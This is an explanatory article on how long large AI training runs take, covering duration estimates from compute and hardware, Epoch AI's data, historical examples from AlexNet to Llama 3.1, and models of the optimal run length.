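# How long large AI training runs take: measured trends in wall-clock duration

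## How the length of a training run is defined and measured

In the early 2010s, a typical notable AI model (such as one with record performance or many citations) took days to train. The largest models of 2023 to 2025 took about three months, according to data from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development.

For this purpose, a model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are more or less random when training starts. A program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and usually longest stage, pretraining, the model learns only to predict the next token. Later stages, together called post-training, shape what the model can do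 and how it behaves.

A training run is one continuous effort to fit a model's parameters, including any restarts. Its wall-clock duration is the calendar time from start to end, including stoppages. Large runs keep thousands of accelerators working in sync for weeks. Accelerators are chips built or used for AI training, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). When something breaks, the operators restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

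### From compute to days

Developers often leave the duration out of their papers. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, needed it for their cost estimates and had trouble finding it, so they worked from the product of chips and hours instead. An outsider can often recover the missing number, though, because a simple identity, which appears in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, ties it to quantities that developers publish more readily:

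training compute = accelerators × peak FLOP per second × utilization × duration

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Peak FLOP per second is the top speed the manufacturer quotes for one accelerator, and it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA lists the H100 GPU's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8, so assuming the wrong format makes the calculated duration wrong by a factor of two.

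Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or for results from other chips, and because the work rarely divides evenly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how its staff fill gaps in the data, puts typical utilization in large distributed runs at around 30 to 50%.

Dividing the compute by the first three factors on the right gives the duration. If the compute isn't reported, the usual estimate for a dense language model, where every parameter is used to process every token, is 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameter should change takes four more. If the training speed in tokens per second is available, dividing the number of tokens by that speed gives the duration more directly. Training on a trillion tokens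 at 161,280 tokens per second, the speed in an NVIDIA benchmarking example, takes about 72 days.

The formula cannot always be used to work out a run's duration. When nobody can count the operations, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware and the training time, so calculating the duration from that estimate only gives back the training time used to make it. Total chip-time is not enough either, unless the number of chips is known. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train (the V100 is an older NVIDIA GPU). That is enough to estimate the compute, at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the run could have used 250 chips for ten days or 2,500 chips for one day.

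### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good test because Meta published nearly all the inputs. They appear in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical paper. Pretraining covered 15.6 trillion tokens and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also what the rule of six gives. It ran on up to 16,384 H100s, with utilization between 38 and 43% depending on the configuration. At 40%, the sum is:

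16,384 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5.9 million seconds, or about 68 days

The run would take 68 days if all 16,384 GPUs ran continuously from start to finish. If Meta had not published its utilization, the typical range of 30 to 50% would have given an estimate of between 54 and 90 days.

Accelerator-hours (the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours each was in use) give another estimate of duration. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model. Spread over 16,384 GPUs, that is 1,882 hours each, or 78 days. Epoch AI's table gives 89 days, with no derivation.

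Stoppages explain most of the gap between 68 and 78 days. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time, despite frequent hardware failures. At exactly 90%, 68 days of training would take about 75 days and use close to 30 million GPU-hours, not far from the total on the model card. Slower stretches could account for the rest. For instance, Meta used smaller batches early in the run and got only 38% utilization when training on very long texts. The card's total may also include some post-training.

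The 11-day difference between 78 and 89 days probably has another explanation, and a change in cluster size is plausible. Meta also lists a pretraining configuration with 8,192 GPUs, which would use half as many GPU-hours per day as 16,384. If Meta had trained for 21 days on 8,192 GPUs and 68 days on 16,384, the run would have lasted 89 days and used 30.87 million GPU-hours, very close to the total on the model card. This split is hypothetical, because Meta did not publish how long it used each configuration. Post-training could also explain the difference, since Epoch AI includes it in training time. For this model, it involved six rounds, each with newly collected human feedback.

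The highest of the three figures is about 30% above the lowest, yet all three could be correct. When the figures for two models come from different kinds of source, a difference of that size is therefore weak evidence that one took longer to train.

### What counts as the length of a run

Readers can easily mistake accelerator-hours for calendar time. Meta's model card uses "training time" to mean total GPU time. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later updates, lists both units in a single column. Its entry for the first LLaMA model is 504 hours of calendar time, or 21 days. Its entry for Llama 3.1 is 30.84 million hours, which would be about 3,500 years if it were also calendar time. Accelerator-hours are a reasonable guide to cost but a poor guide to duration, since doubling the number of chips roughly halves the calendar time and leaves the accelerator-hours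 about the same.

The length of a run also depends on whether unproductive hours are counted. Engineers track goodput, the share of elapsed time that yields lasting training progress, though developers define it differently. Meta's 90% is one version. Someone comparing the efficiency of two clusters may want productive time alone, which is roughly what the 68-day figure for Llama 3.1 measures. A measure of how long a developer waits for a model should include the stoppages.

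The choice of stages can matter more than either of these. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full record. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. Pretraining, including two shorter stages at its end, took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about 9. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to produce version 3.1. The training run therefore lasted 47, 56 or 77 days, depending on which stages are counted. The extra 21 days used only 224 GPUs, so they added more than a third to the duration but less than a tenth to the accelerator-hours.

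The same run is a documented case of cluster growth, which is a possible explanation for the Llama 3.1 figures. Its initial pretraining phase ran for 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024. The phase lasted 44.5 days, but dividing its total GPU-days by 1,024 would give just under 40.

The starting point of a run is also debatable. Before the final run, developers train smaller models, test settings and abandon attempts that go wrong. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the whole development of a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run (90% interval). They based this on the histories of GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM and on data about Meta's infrastructure. The same multiple does not apply to calendar time, because experiments can run side by side on small parts of a cluster or last for months while using little compute. A duration that included them would measure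 the length of the research project, which is harder to date.

A duration derived from a compute figure depends on what that figure includes. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) tells developers of the most capable models to count fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data, including samples they later discard. They may leave out failed experiments and evaluations. If a developer merges several trained models into one, the compute for all of them counts. Near the end of pretraining, the Olmo 3 team trained two copies in parallel on 512 GPUs each and then merged them. Under the guidelines, both copies would add to the compute, even though they trained during the same day and a half. The Commission also accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true value, and any error in the estimate causes the same percentage error in a duration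 derived from it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for these models addresses the ambiguity in its *Model Documentation Form*, where developers describe what period they count as training time and give its length in both wall-clock days and hardware days, to at least one significant figure. Rounded to one significant figure, the three Llama 3.1 figures would still differ, at 70, 80 and 90 days. Only regulators receive the answers, on request and under confidentiality rules, so the form adds little to the public record.

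### How Epoch AI records training time

Most public evidence on trends in duration comes from Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,700 machine learning models from 1950 onward. Epoch AI assembled it from literature reviews, conference proceedings, highly cited papers and suggestions from individuals. Staff update it from academic publications, press releases, online news and a weekly automated web search for new releases. Epoch AI considers a model notable if it improved the state of the art on a recognized benchmark, gathered over 1,000 citations, had more than a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to develop, or has clear historical importance.

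Epoch AI defines training time as the time elapsed during training, not chip-hours, so ten GPUs running for one hour count as one hour. The entry should cover all training phases, including post-training, but exclude time spent training a previously published base model. Staff have entered a training time for 558 of 3,731 models. An older version of the instructions, in the *Epoch Database Guide*, specified wall-clock time but did not mention phases, so some earlier entries may cover only pretraining.

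Entries may also fall short of the definition by leaving out time when the GPUs sat idle between restarts. The sample entry, for Meta's Llama 2-70B, gives a duration of 1,728 hours, or 72 days. The same record lists 1,720,320 GPU-hours and about 1,000 GPUs, which implies about 1,720 hours. The near match suggests that someone calculated the duration from those figures rather than from start and end dates, in which case it may exclude any idle time.

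Epoch AI's records give no error range for training time. Their confidence levels, which run from "confident" (within a factor of about 3) through "likely" (10) to "speculative" (about 30), apply to compute, parameters and dataset size. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, lists a duration of 95 days, but its compute estimate is speculative and relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration. Developers sometimes say only that training took "months", and Epoch AI also treats estimates based on such statements as speculative.

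Epoch AI excludes fine-tuned versions of other models when it fits trends. A developer can fine-tune an existing model in hours, and the entry for the new model leaves out the base model's training time. Including many such entries would lower the trend even if building a model from scratch took as long as before. Because of this exclusion, the fits mostly describe pretraining. They would omit, for example, a run in which a company spent months on reinforcement learning with an already published base model.

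Some of the fits use only frontier models, meaning those among the largest by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI used the top 10 in its study of what drives compute growth and the top 5 in its study of the longest runs, so a model can count as frontier in one study but not the other.

### How to read a growth factor

Durations in the table from Epoch AI run from 0.03 days, well under an hour, for the drone-racing system Swift to 296 days for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. A straight line through raw numbers with that spread would follow the few longest runs and ignore the rest. Analysts therefore take the logarithm of each duration first and fit the line to that, a method called a log-linear fit:

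ln(duration) = a + b × (date in years)

On this scale, a change from 1 day to 2 counts as much as one from 50 days to 100. A constant slope b means that durations multiply by the same factor, g = eᵇ, every year. A factor of 1.2, often written 1.2x, means that they grow 20% a year.

The time it takes for durations to double follows from the factor:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g

Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models have lengthened by 1.2x a year since 2010, which gives a doubling time of about 3.8 years (0.693 ÷ 0.182). For the largest language models since 2020, it found growth of 1.4x a year, which gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years (0.693 ÷ 0.336). Over ten years, 1.2x a year compounds to a sixfold increase and 1.4x to a 29-fold one.

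Each fit rests on a limited number of models, so a slightly different set would have given a different slope. To measure how much the slope could vary, Epoch AI used bootstrapping. It drew models at random from its sample, allowing repeats, refitted the line, and did this 500 times. The spread of the 500 slopes gives a range for the growth factor. Epoch AI published the 10th and 90th percentiles, which enclose the middle 80% of the slopes, but gave a 90% interval for its fit to the largest language models. An 80% range is narrower than a 90% range from the same data, so the two fits are slightly harder to compare than they look.

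These fits use publication dates, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. If that delay is constant, the line shifts later but its slope does not change. If developers now hold finished models back for longer than they used to, the publication dates are more spread out than the training dates, and the fitted growth factor is somewhat too low.

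## From days to months, 2010 to 2022

Epoch AI's table gives training times for 50 notable models published from 2010 to 2017. About half trained in three days or less, and only one took longer than 30 days. For the 94 models published from 2018 to 2022, the median was 13 days, and 23 took longer than 30 days.

The typical run hardly lengthened before 2018. The median is 3 days for models published from 2010 to 2012 and 3.3 days for those published from 2013 to 2017, so growth was not steady at the fitted rate of 1.2x a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 on. Most of the extra compute in the early years must therefore have come from faster chips and more of them. The medians are rough, because the table leaves out models with no known training time and mixes small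 university projects with the largest company ones.

### Days and weeks on one machine

AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto, won a leading image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reports that the network took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 GPUs, consumer graphics cards with 3 GB of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so the team put half of it on each. Training went about 90 times through the contest's 1.2 million images, which came from the public ImageNet collection. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, so its total training time was longer than the five to six days for one.

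AlexNet's reported training time is consistent with its hardware. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimated the model's training compute in two ways. Two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second each, running for 5.5 days at an assumed utilization of 33%, would perform 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the network's operations directly gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Two years later, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described a family of deeper image networks from Oxford. Each took two to three weeks to train on four Titan Black GPUs, depending on the design. For the version called VGG16, Epoch AI lists 21 days, the top of that range, while OpenAI assumed 15. On Epoch AI's figures, training VGG16 took about 25 times as much compute as training AlexNet. It ran on twice as many GPUs, each with about three times the peak speed,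 for nearly four times as long.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a machine translation model with 384 million parameters, usually called Seq2Seq. One GPU processed about 1,700 words a second, which they found too slow. They split the model across eight GPUs in one machine and reached 6,300 words a second, so eight times the hardware gave less than four times the speed. Training took about ten days, and would have taken more than five weeks at the speed of a single GPU.

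The ten-day figure is consistent with the training speed, since processing 652 million words of text 7.5 times at 6,300 words a second takes nine days. The compute figure in Epoch AI's table, 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, is harder to reconcile with ten days. OpenAI assumed the GPUs were K20s, and eight of those could not have done half that much computation in ten days, even at full speed. OpenAI's figure of 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is more plausible for a single run. Epoch AI's figure may cover all five networks that the team averaged for its best result.

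*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind most large language models since. The team, at Google, also used one machine with eight GPUs. Their larger model trained for 3.5 days, or 300,000 steps of about a second each, and the smaller one for 12 hours. The Transformer's main advantage for training is that it processes all the words of a sentence in parallel, whereas Seq2Seq processes them one after another, which makes it hard to keep many chips busy.

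That advantage probably mattered less than the faster chips, since the run used only eight GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the larger Transformer took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about as much compute as a single Seq2Seq run. It finished in roughly a third of the time on P100 GPUs, which had about three times the peak speed of K20s. Vaswani and colleagues put the compute three times higher, at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gap would result if they assumed that the GPUs ran at full speed and Epoch AI assumed a third of that. It does not affect the duration, which the paper reports directly.

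The table below lists these runs and the one for Google's JFT image model, the only run from before 2018 that lasted more than 30 days. The compute figures are from Epoch AI, except the Seq2Seq figure, which is from OpenAI.

| Model | Published | Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 GTX 580 GPUs | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5–6 days |
| VGG16 | 2014 | 4 Titan Black GPUs | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2–3 weeks |
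| Seq2Seq | 2014 | 8 GPUs | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | about 10 days |
| Transformer (larger version) | 2017 | 8 P100 GPUs | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 days |
| JFT | 2017 | 50 K80 GPUs | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | about 2 months |

### What kept early runs short

A team with two GPUs could have trained a network for a year but would have gained little, because memory limited the network's size and a small network trained repeatedly on the same data eventually stops improving. Simonyan and Zisserman lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) whenever accuracy stopped improving, which happened three times, and ended training after 74 passes through the data.

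Using more GPUs was difficult too. OpenAI found that most large training runs from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, because few groups had the infrastructure to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100. Each GPU usually processed a different part of the data, and each additional GPU brought a smaller benefit.

Google had much larger clusters early on, but they did not lead to much larger runs. *Large Scale Distributed Systems for Training Neural Networks* (Dean and Vinyals, 2015), a tutorial on the company's methods, gives a training time of one week for a model that learned from 10 million unlabeled YouTube images on 16,000 processor cores across 1,000 machines. Epoch AI lists what appears to be the same model at three days and 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, only slightly more compute than AlexNet's two graphics cards performed in five or six days.

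Data was the next limit. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Google researchers Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) noted that the largest datasets for training image models had stayed the same size for five years, even though GPUs had become faster and networks larger. Researchers were still training 101-layer networks on the same million or so ImageNet images as AlexNet. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, had already been large enough to memorize much of that data. Krizhevsky and colleagues had to crop, shift and mirror the images at random to prevent this, and would otherwise have had to use a much smaller network.

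Researchers also wanted their results soon. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the size of their network depended mainly on GPU memory and on "the amount of training time that we are willing to tolerate." A slide by Dean and Vinyals sorted experiments by how long a researcher waits for the result. Minutes or hours allow interactive research, and one to four days is tolerable if many experiments run in parallel. At one to four weeks, progress stalls, and only "high value experiments" are worth running. For anything over a month, their advice was "Don't even try."

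Two years later, Sun and colleagues trained a standard image network on JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of 300 million images, to see how much performance would improve with a few hundred times as much data as in ImageNet. The full schedule was 90 million steps, or about ten passes through the data. They had enough data to keep improving the network, but stopped for lack of time after 36 million steps, or about four passes. That took about two months on 50 GPUs, so the full schedule would have taken about five.

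A larger cluster eased that limit within a year. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of large image datasets, compares the JFT run with a 2018 run on Instagram photographs, which took 22 days on 336 GPUs. Epoch AI's entry for what appears to be the Instagram model lists about ten times the compute of the JFT run. The Instagram run used nearly seven times as many GPUs and took about a third of the time.

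### Larger clusters and longer runs, 2018 to 2022

From late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the compute expected from the general trend. Sevilla and colleagues say this began with AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. These runs varied in length. Epoch AI lists 29 days for the 2016 version of AlphaGo and 20 days for its successor, AlphaGo Zero, but only one day for AlphaZero, which used more than 200 times the compute of AlexNet.

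Training times for language models varied just as much at first. ELMo, released in 2018, took two weeks on three GPUs, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). Epoch AI's table lists 30 days for OpenAI's GPT-1. This roughly matches OpenAI's later description of one machine running for a few weeks, from a talk covered in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Keynote on Building Scalable AI Infrastructure*. *BERT* (2018) reports that BERT-Large, which Google released four months after GPT-1, took four days on 64 TPU chips. BERT-Large used about 16 times as much compute as GPT-1 but trained in less than a seventh of the time.

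A large model could also train quickly. In late 2018, a Google team trained a language model with 4.9 billion parameters in 13 hours on a 512-core TPU cluster (*Mesh-TensorFlow*, 2018). The model had nearly 13 times as many parameters as Seq2Seq, which had taken ten days to train.

BERT also made long runs more worthwhile, because a developer could spread the cost of one run over many uses. Google pretrained it once, on 3.3 billion words, and could then adapt it to many tasks with a short round of fine-tuning. Longer training also improved accuracy. The smaller version of BERT scored almost one percentage point higher on a standard language test after a million steps of pretraining than after 500,000. Text was plentiful, too. By the rule of six, GPT-3's compute corresponds to about 300 billion tokens.

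The table below lists the largest language models that followed, along with some that took unusually long to train. The last column is training compute divided by duration, which gives the average speed of the whole cluster. This is a rough guide to the cluster's size when the number of chips is missing.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | Average speed (quadrillion FLOP per second) |
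|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google | Oct 2018 | 0.34 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 240 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, NVIDIA | Oct 2021 | 530 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 | 310 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | 280 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 | 190 |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 540 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 450 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 33 | 150 |
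| BLOOM | BigScience | Jul 2022 | 176 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 117 | 37 |
| AlexaTM 20B | Amazon | Aug 2022 | 20 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 120 | 19 |

The 15-day figure for GPT-3 is best treated as an estimate, because Epoch AI does not explain how it was derived. To finish in that time, OpenAI's cluster would have had to be faster on average than the one DeepMind used for Gopher a year and a half later. That is possible, but at Gopher's average speed, GPT-3 would have taken about 19 days.

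From BERT-Large to GPT-3, compute grew about 1,100-fold and duration only about fourfold, so nearly all of the growth came from faster and larger clusters. After GPT-3, longer runs contributed more. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and ran for more than four times as long, on a cluster that was less than twice as fast. How much each factor contributed depends on GPT-3's duration, which is uncertain. Comparing PaLM with Gopher avoids this uncertainty and suggests a smaller contribution from longer runs. PaLM used four times as much compute as Gopher, ran for 1.7 times as long, and had 2.4 times the average speed.

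### OPT-175B and BLOOM

PaLM used far more compute than any other model in Epoch AI's table up to the end of 2022, but three other language models published that year took longer to train. One of them, BLOOM, took three and a half times as long as Meta's OPT-175B, although the two models are almost the same size and BLOOM used about 14% less compute.

BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained BLOOM on a French supercomputer called Jean Zay. In *SAKURAONE*, a paper about a Japanese computing cluster, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) used BLOOM as a reference for planning their own system. They reported that BLOOM trained on 384 A100 GPUs for 3.5 months and used 1.08 million GPU-hours. Dividing those hours across 384 GPUs gives 117 days, which matches Epoch AI's figure but is about ten days longer than 3.5 months.

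These figures imply that each of BLOOM's GPUs averaged about 95 trillion FLOP per second, roughly 30% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion and at the low end of the typical range for utilization. BLOOM's training was therefore slow mainly because 384 GPUs are few for a model of its size. OPT-175B's cluster was about four times as fast on average. At 30 to 50% utilization, Meta would have needed about 970 to 1,600 A100s to reach that speed. With four times as many GPUs at the same utilization, BigScience would have trained BLOOM in about 29 days.

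Part of the gap could come from how the two durations were recorded. The 33 days listed for OPT-175B may leave out stoppages, which Meta described in detail in its public logbook of the run. But even if OPT-175B had taken twice that long, BLOOM would still have taken about 50 days longer.

AlexaTM 20B had a ninth as many parameters as BLOOM and used about half the compute, yet it took three days longer to train. DeepMind's programming model AlphaCode, published six months earlier, used slightly more compute than AlexaTM but took only 6.1 days, according to Epoch AI's table. Image generators can also take a long time to train on little compute. NVIDIA and Aalto University's StyleGAN3-R took 94 days, a month longer than PaLM, with about a thousandth of PaLM's compute.

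A list of the longest runs of 2022 would therefore reflect which developers had small clusters more than which built the largest models. This is one reason to look at frontier models separately when measuring whether training runs are getting longer.

### OpenAI Five

The longest run in Epoch AI's table is the 296 days for OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 system from 2019. It does not belong in that comparison because OpenAI repeatedly changed the model during that time and continued training it after each change. When OpenAI later trained the system again, it took much less time.

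OpenAI did much of its experimenting on OpenAI Five during the run, so the 296 days are closer to the length of a development project than of a training run. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play another video game, StarCraft II, used about 1.6 times as much compute but took 44 days. Excluding OpenAI Five, the longest run published from 2010 to 2022 is AlexaTM 20B's, at 120 days.

### The same job in less time

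The largest training runs grew from days to months, but the time needed for a given job fell sharply. AlexNet took five to six days to train on ImageNet in 2012. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues trained a newer network on ImageNet in one hour. Faster chips and larger clusters made both trends possible, since developers can use them to finish the same job sooner or to attempt a bigger one.

Better methods also shortened training. In 2018, researchers at Facebook and Google matched the larger Transformer's accuracy at translating English into German after less than five hours of training on eight GPUs. The original had taken 3.5 days on the same number of GPUs. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) reports a nearly fivefold speedup from storing numbers with fewer bits and training on larger batches. Newer GPUs probably account for much of the remaining speedup.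 With 128 GPUs, the team reached higher accuracy in 85 minutes.

Larger batches also let a developer spread a fixed job over more chips. If each batch holds twice as many examples, training needs half as many steps to get through the data, and additional chips can process the extra examples at the same time. At first, batches could grow only so far before the finished model became less accurate. A training algorithm called LAMB raised that limit. *Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) reports that researchers used LAMB to cut the training time of BERT-Large from over 80 hours on 64 TPU chips to 76 minutes on 1,024 chips, with no loss of accuracy. They used 16 times as many chips and finished about 63 times as fast, so total chip-time fell by about three-quarters.

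Adding chips usually shortens training less than proportionally. According to Dean and Vinyals, when Google raised the number of copies of an image network training in parallel from 10 to 50, the time to reach a given point fell from 80.3 hours to 19.6, so five times the hardware made training about four times as fast.

The MLPerf benchmarks, run by an industry and academic consortium, are the best-known public contests in training speed. They measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. This allows a fair comparison between clusters, but the results can be mistaken for the training times of whole models.

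The GPT-3 benchmark, for example, covers less than half a percent of the full training run. In unofficial tests that followed the MLPerf rules, Konishi and colleagues completed the benchmark in 105 minutes on 256 H100 GPUs and in 42 minutes on 768. At the speeds they measured, each test processed between 1.1 and 1.4 billion tokens, while the full GPT-3 run covered about 300 billion.

By June 2026, Microsoft had completed the benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B in just over seven minutes on 8,192 GPUs, according to the Azure blog post *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026). Meta's own training run for that model took between 68 and 89 days, depending on how one counts, on up to 16,384 GPUs. Microsoft's newer chips explain only a small part of the difference. To do all 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the original run in seven minutes, each GPU would have needed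 to run at about 11,000 times the peak speed of an H100.

The benchmark is a much smaller job. At 1.27 seconds a step, the average Microsoft measured, seven minutes is enough for about 330 steps, whereas the original Transformer trained for 300,000. Even if every GPU had sustained ten times the H100's 16-bit peak, the cluster could have done less than 0.1% of Llama 3.1's pretraining in that time.

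## Why very long runs may not pay: the 2022 model and its tests

Training for longer is the simplest way to put more compute into a model. A cluster does four times as much computation in a year as in three months, and the developer doesn't have to buy more chips. Yet OpenAI Five was the only run in Epoch AI's table from 2010 to 2022 that lasted longer than 120 days. One possible reason is that chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a very long run would do better to wait and start a shorter one later.

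In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for the longest run worth doing. With Epoch AI's 2025 inputs, the formula gives about 8.6 months.

The gains from waiting can be large. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost an estimated $100,000 to train in 2019. Five years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700, Sevilla said in Filan's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. That is a 143-fold drop, or about 2.7x a year.

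### The trade-off between time and better chips

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants to do as much computation as possible before a fixed deadline. Buying now gives the chips longer to run, but waiting lets the same money buy more computing speed. The model assumes that price-performance, the FLOP per second that a dollar buys, grows exponentially at a constant rate r, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For example, growth of 1.35x a year means r = ln 1.35 = 0.30.

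A run that lasts L years and ends at the deadline T must start at time T − L. If H₀ is the price-performance at time zero, the run's total is:

compute per dollar = H₀ × e^(r(T − L)) × L

The derivative with respect to L is H₀ × e^(r(T − L)) × (1 − rL). It is positive when L is below 1/r and negative when L is above it, so the developer gets the most compute when:

optimal run length = 1 ÷ r

Neither the deadline nor the budget affects the result. Starting a day earlier adds a day of training but means using slightly older chips. In a short run, the extra day adds a large enough share to the total to make up for the older chips, but in a long run the share is too small to do so.

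Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that the price-performance of GPUs doubles every 2.46 years. This gives r = 0.281 and an optimal run length of 3.6 years.

### Better algorithms and larger budgets

Training methods improve too, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. The model therefore counts effective compute, the number of FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If hardware and algorithms both improve exponentially, their rates add up. The 2022 estimate for algorithms came from image recognition, where efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years (r = 0.54). Adding this to the hardware rate shortens the optimal run to 1.2 years, which is the basis for the report's main claim that runs will probably last less than 14 to 15 months.

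A developer whose budget is growing has another reason to wait. The compute used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months (r = 1.31), far faster than hardware was improving. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the remaining 1.03 of that growth rate to spending, which means budgets grew about 2.8x a year. They counted any growth in run durations as growth in spending, but believed this effect was small.

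| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate | Optimal run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| All three, with chips added during the run | no simple sum | 10.2 months |

These are the corrected figures. The original version used the wrong rate for budgets in the case with all three factors and gave 2.5 months instead of 6.5. Sevilla and colleagues fixed this in June 2023, but the report's summary and conclusion still mention limits of 3 and 2.5 months.

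### Adding chips during a run

The budget results assume that a developer buys all the chips at the start. But a developer can move a run to a larger cluster partway through, as the Olmo 3 team did.

Being able to add chips during a run removes the incentive to wait for a larger budget. Suppose a developer has $1 billion now and will receive another $2 billion in a year. A run started now couldn't use the $2 billion if its chips were fixed at the start. If chips can be added, the developer can spend the $2 billion on next year's chips and use them until the deadline, whether or not the run has already started. The developer only has to decide when to spend the first $1 billion, which depends on how fast hardware is improving. The optimal run length therefore returns to 3.6 years, the same as with hardware progress alone.

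Budgets matter again once algorithms improve, because a developer may have to settle on a training recipe at the start. In the example, starting now would commit next year's $2 billion of chips to this year's recipe. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026, crediting Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. If h, s and b are the growth rates of hardware, software (the algorithms) and budgets, the optimal length L satisfies:

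(1 + s/(b + h)) × hL + (sb/(b + h)²) × (e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1

The equation has no neat algebraic solution, but solving it numerically with the 2022 rates gives 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. This is longer than the 6.5 months for a developer who cannot add chips, but shorter than the 1.2 years for one with a fixed budget.

### The 2025 update

In July 2025, Epoch AI recalculated the optimum for hardware and algorithms with newer estimates. It took algorithmic progress to be 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x, and growth in hardware price-performance to be 1.35x, with a range of 1.25x to 1.47x:

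1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.099 + 0.300) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI put the uncertainty range for the optimal run length at 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress. If hardware progress varies across its range while algorithmic progress stays at 3x, the optimum only changes from 9.1 to 8.1 months. If algorithmic progress rises from 2x to 6x while hardware progress stays at 1.35x, the optimum falls from 12.1 to 5.7 months.

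At these rates, what a dollar can do improves by a factor of 4.05 a year, or about 0.38% a day. On day 90 of a run, one more day of training adds 1/90, or 1.1%, to the total. That is more than 0.38%, so a 90-day run is still too short. The two percentages are equal at about day 261, which gives the 8.6 months.

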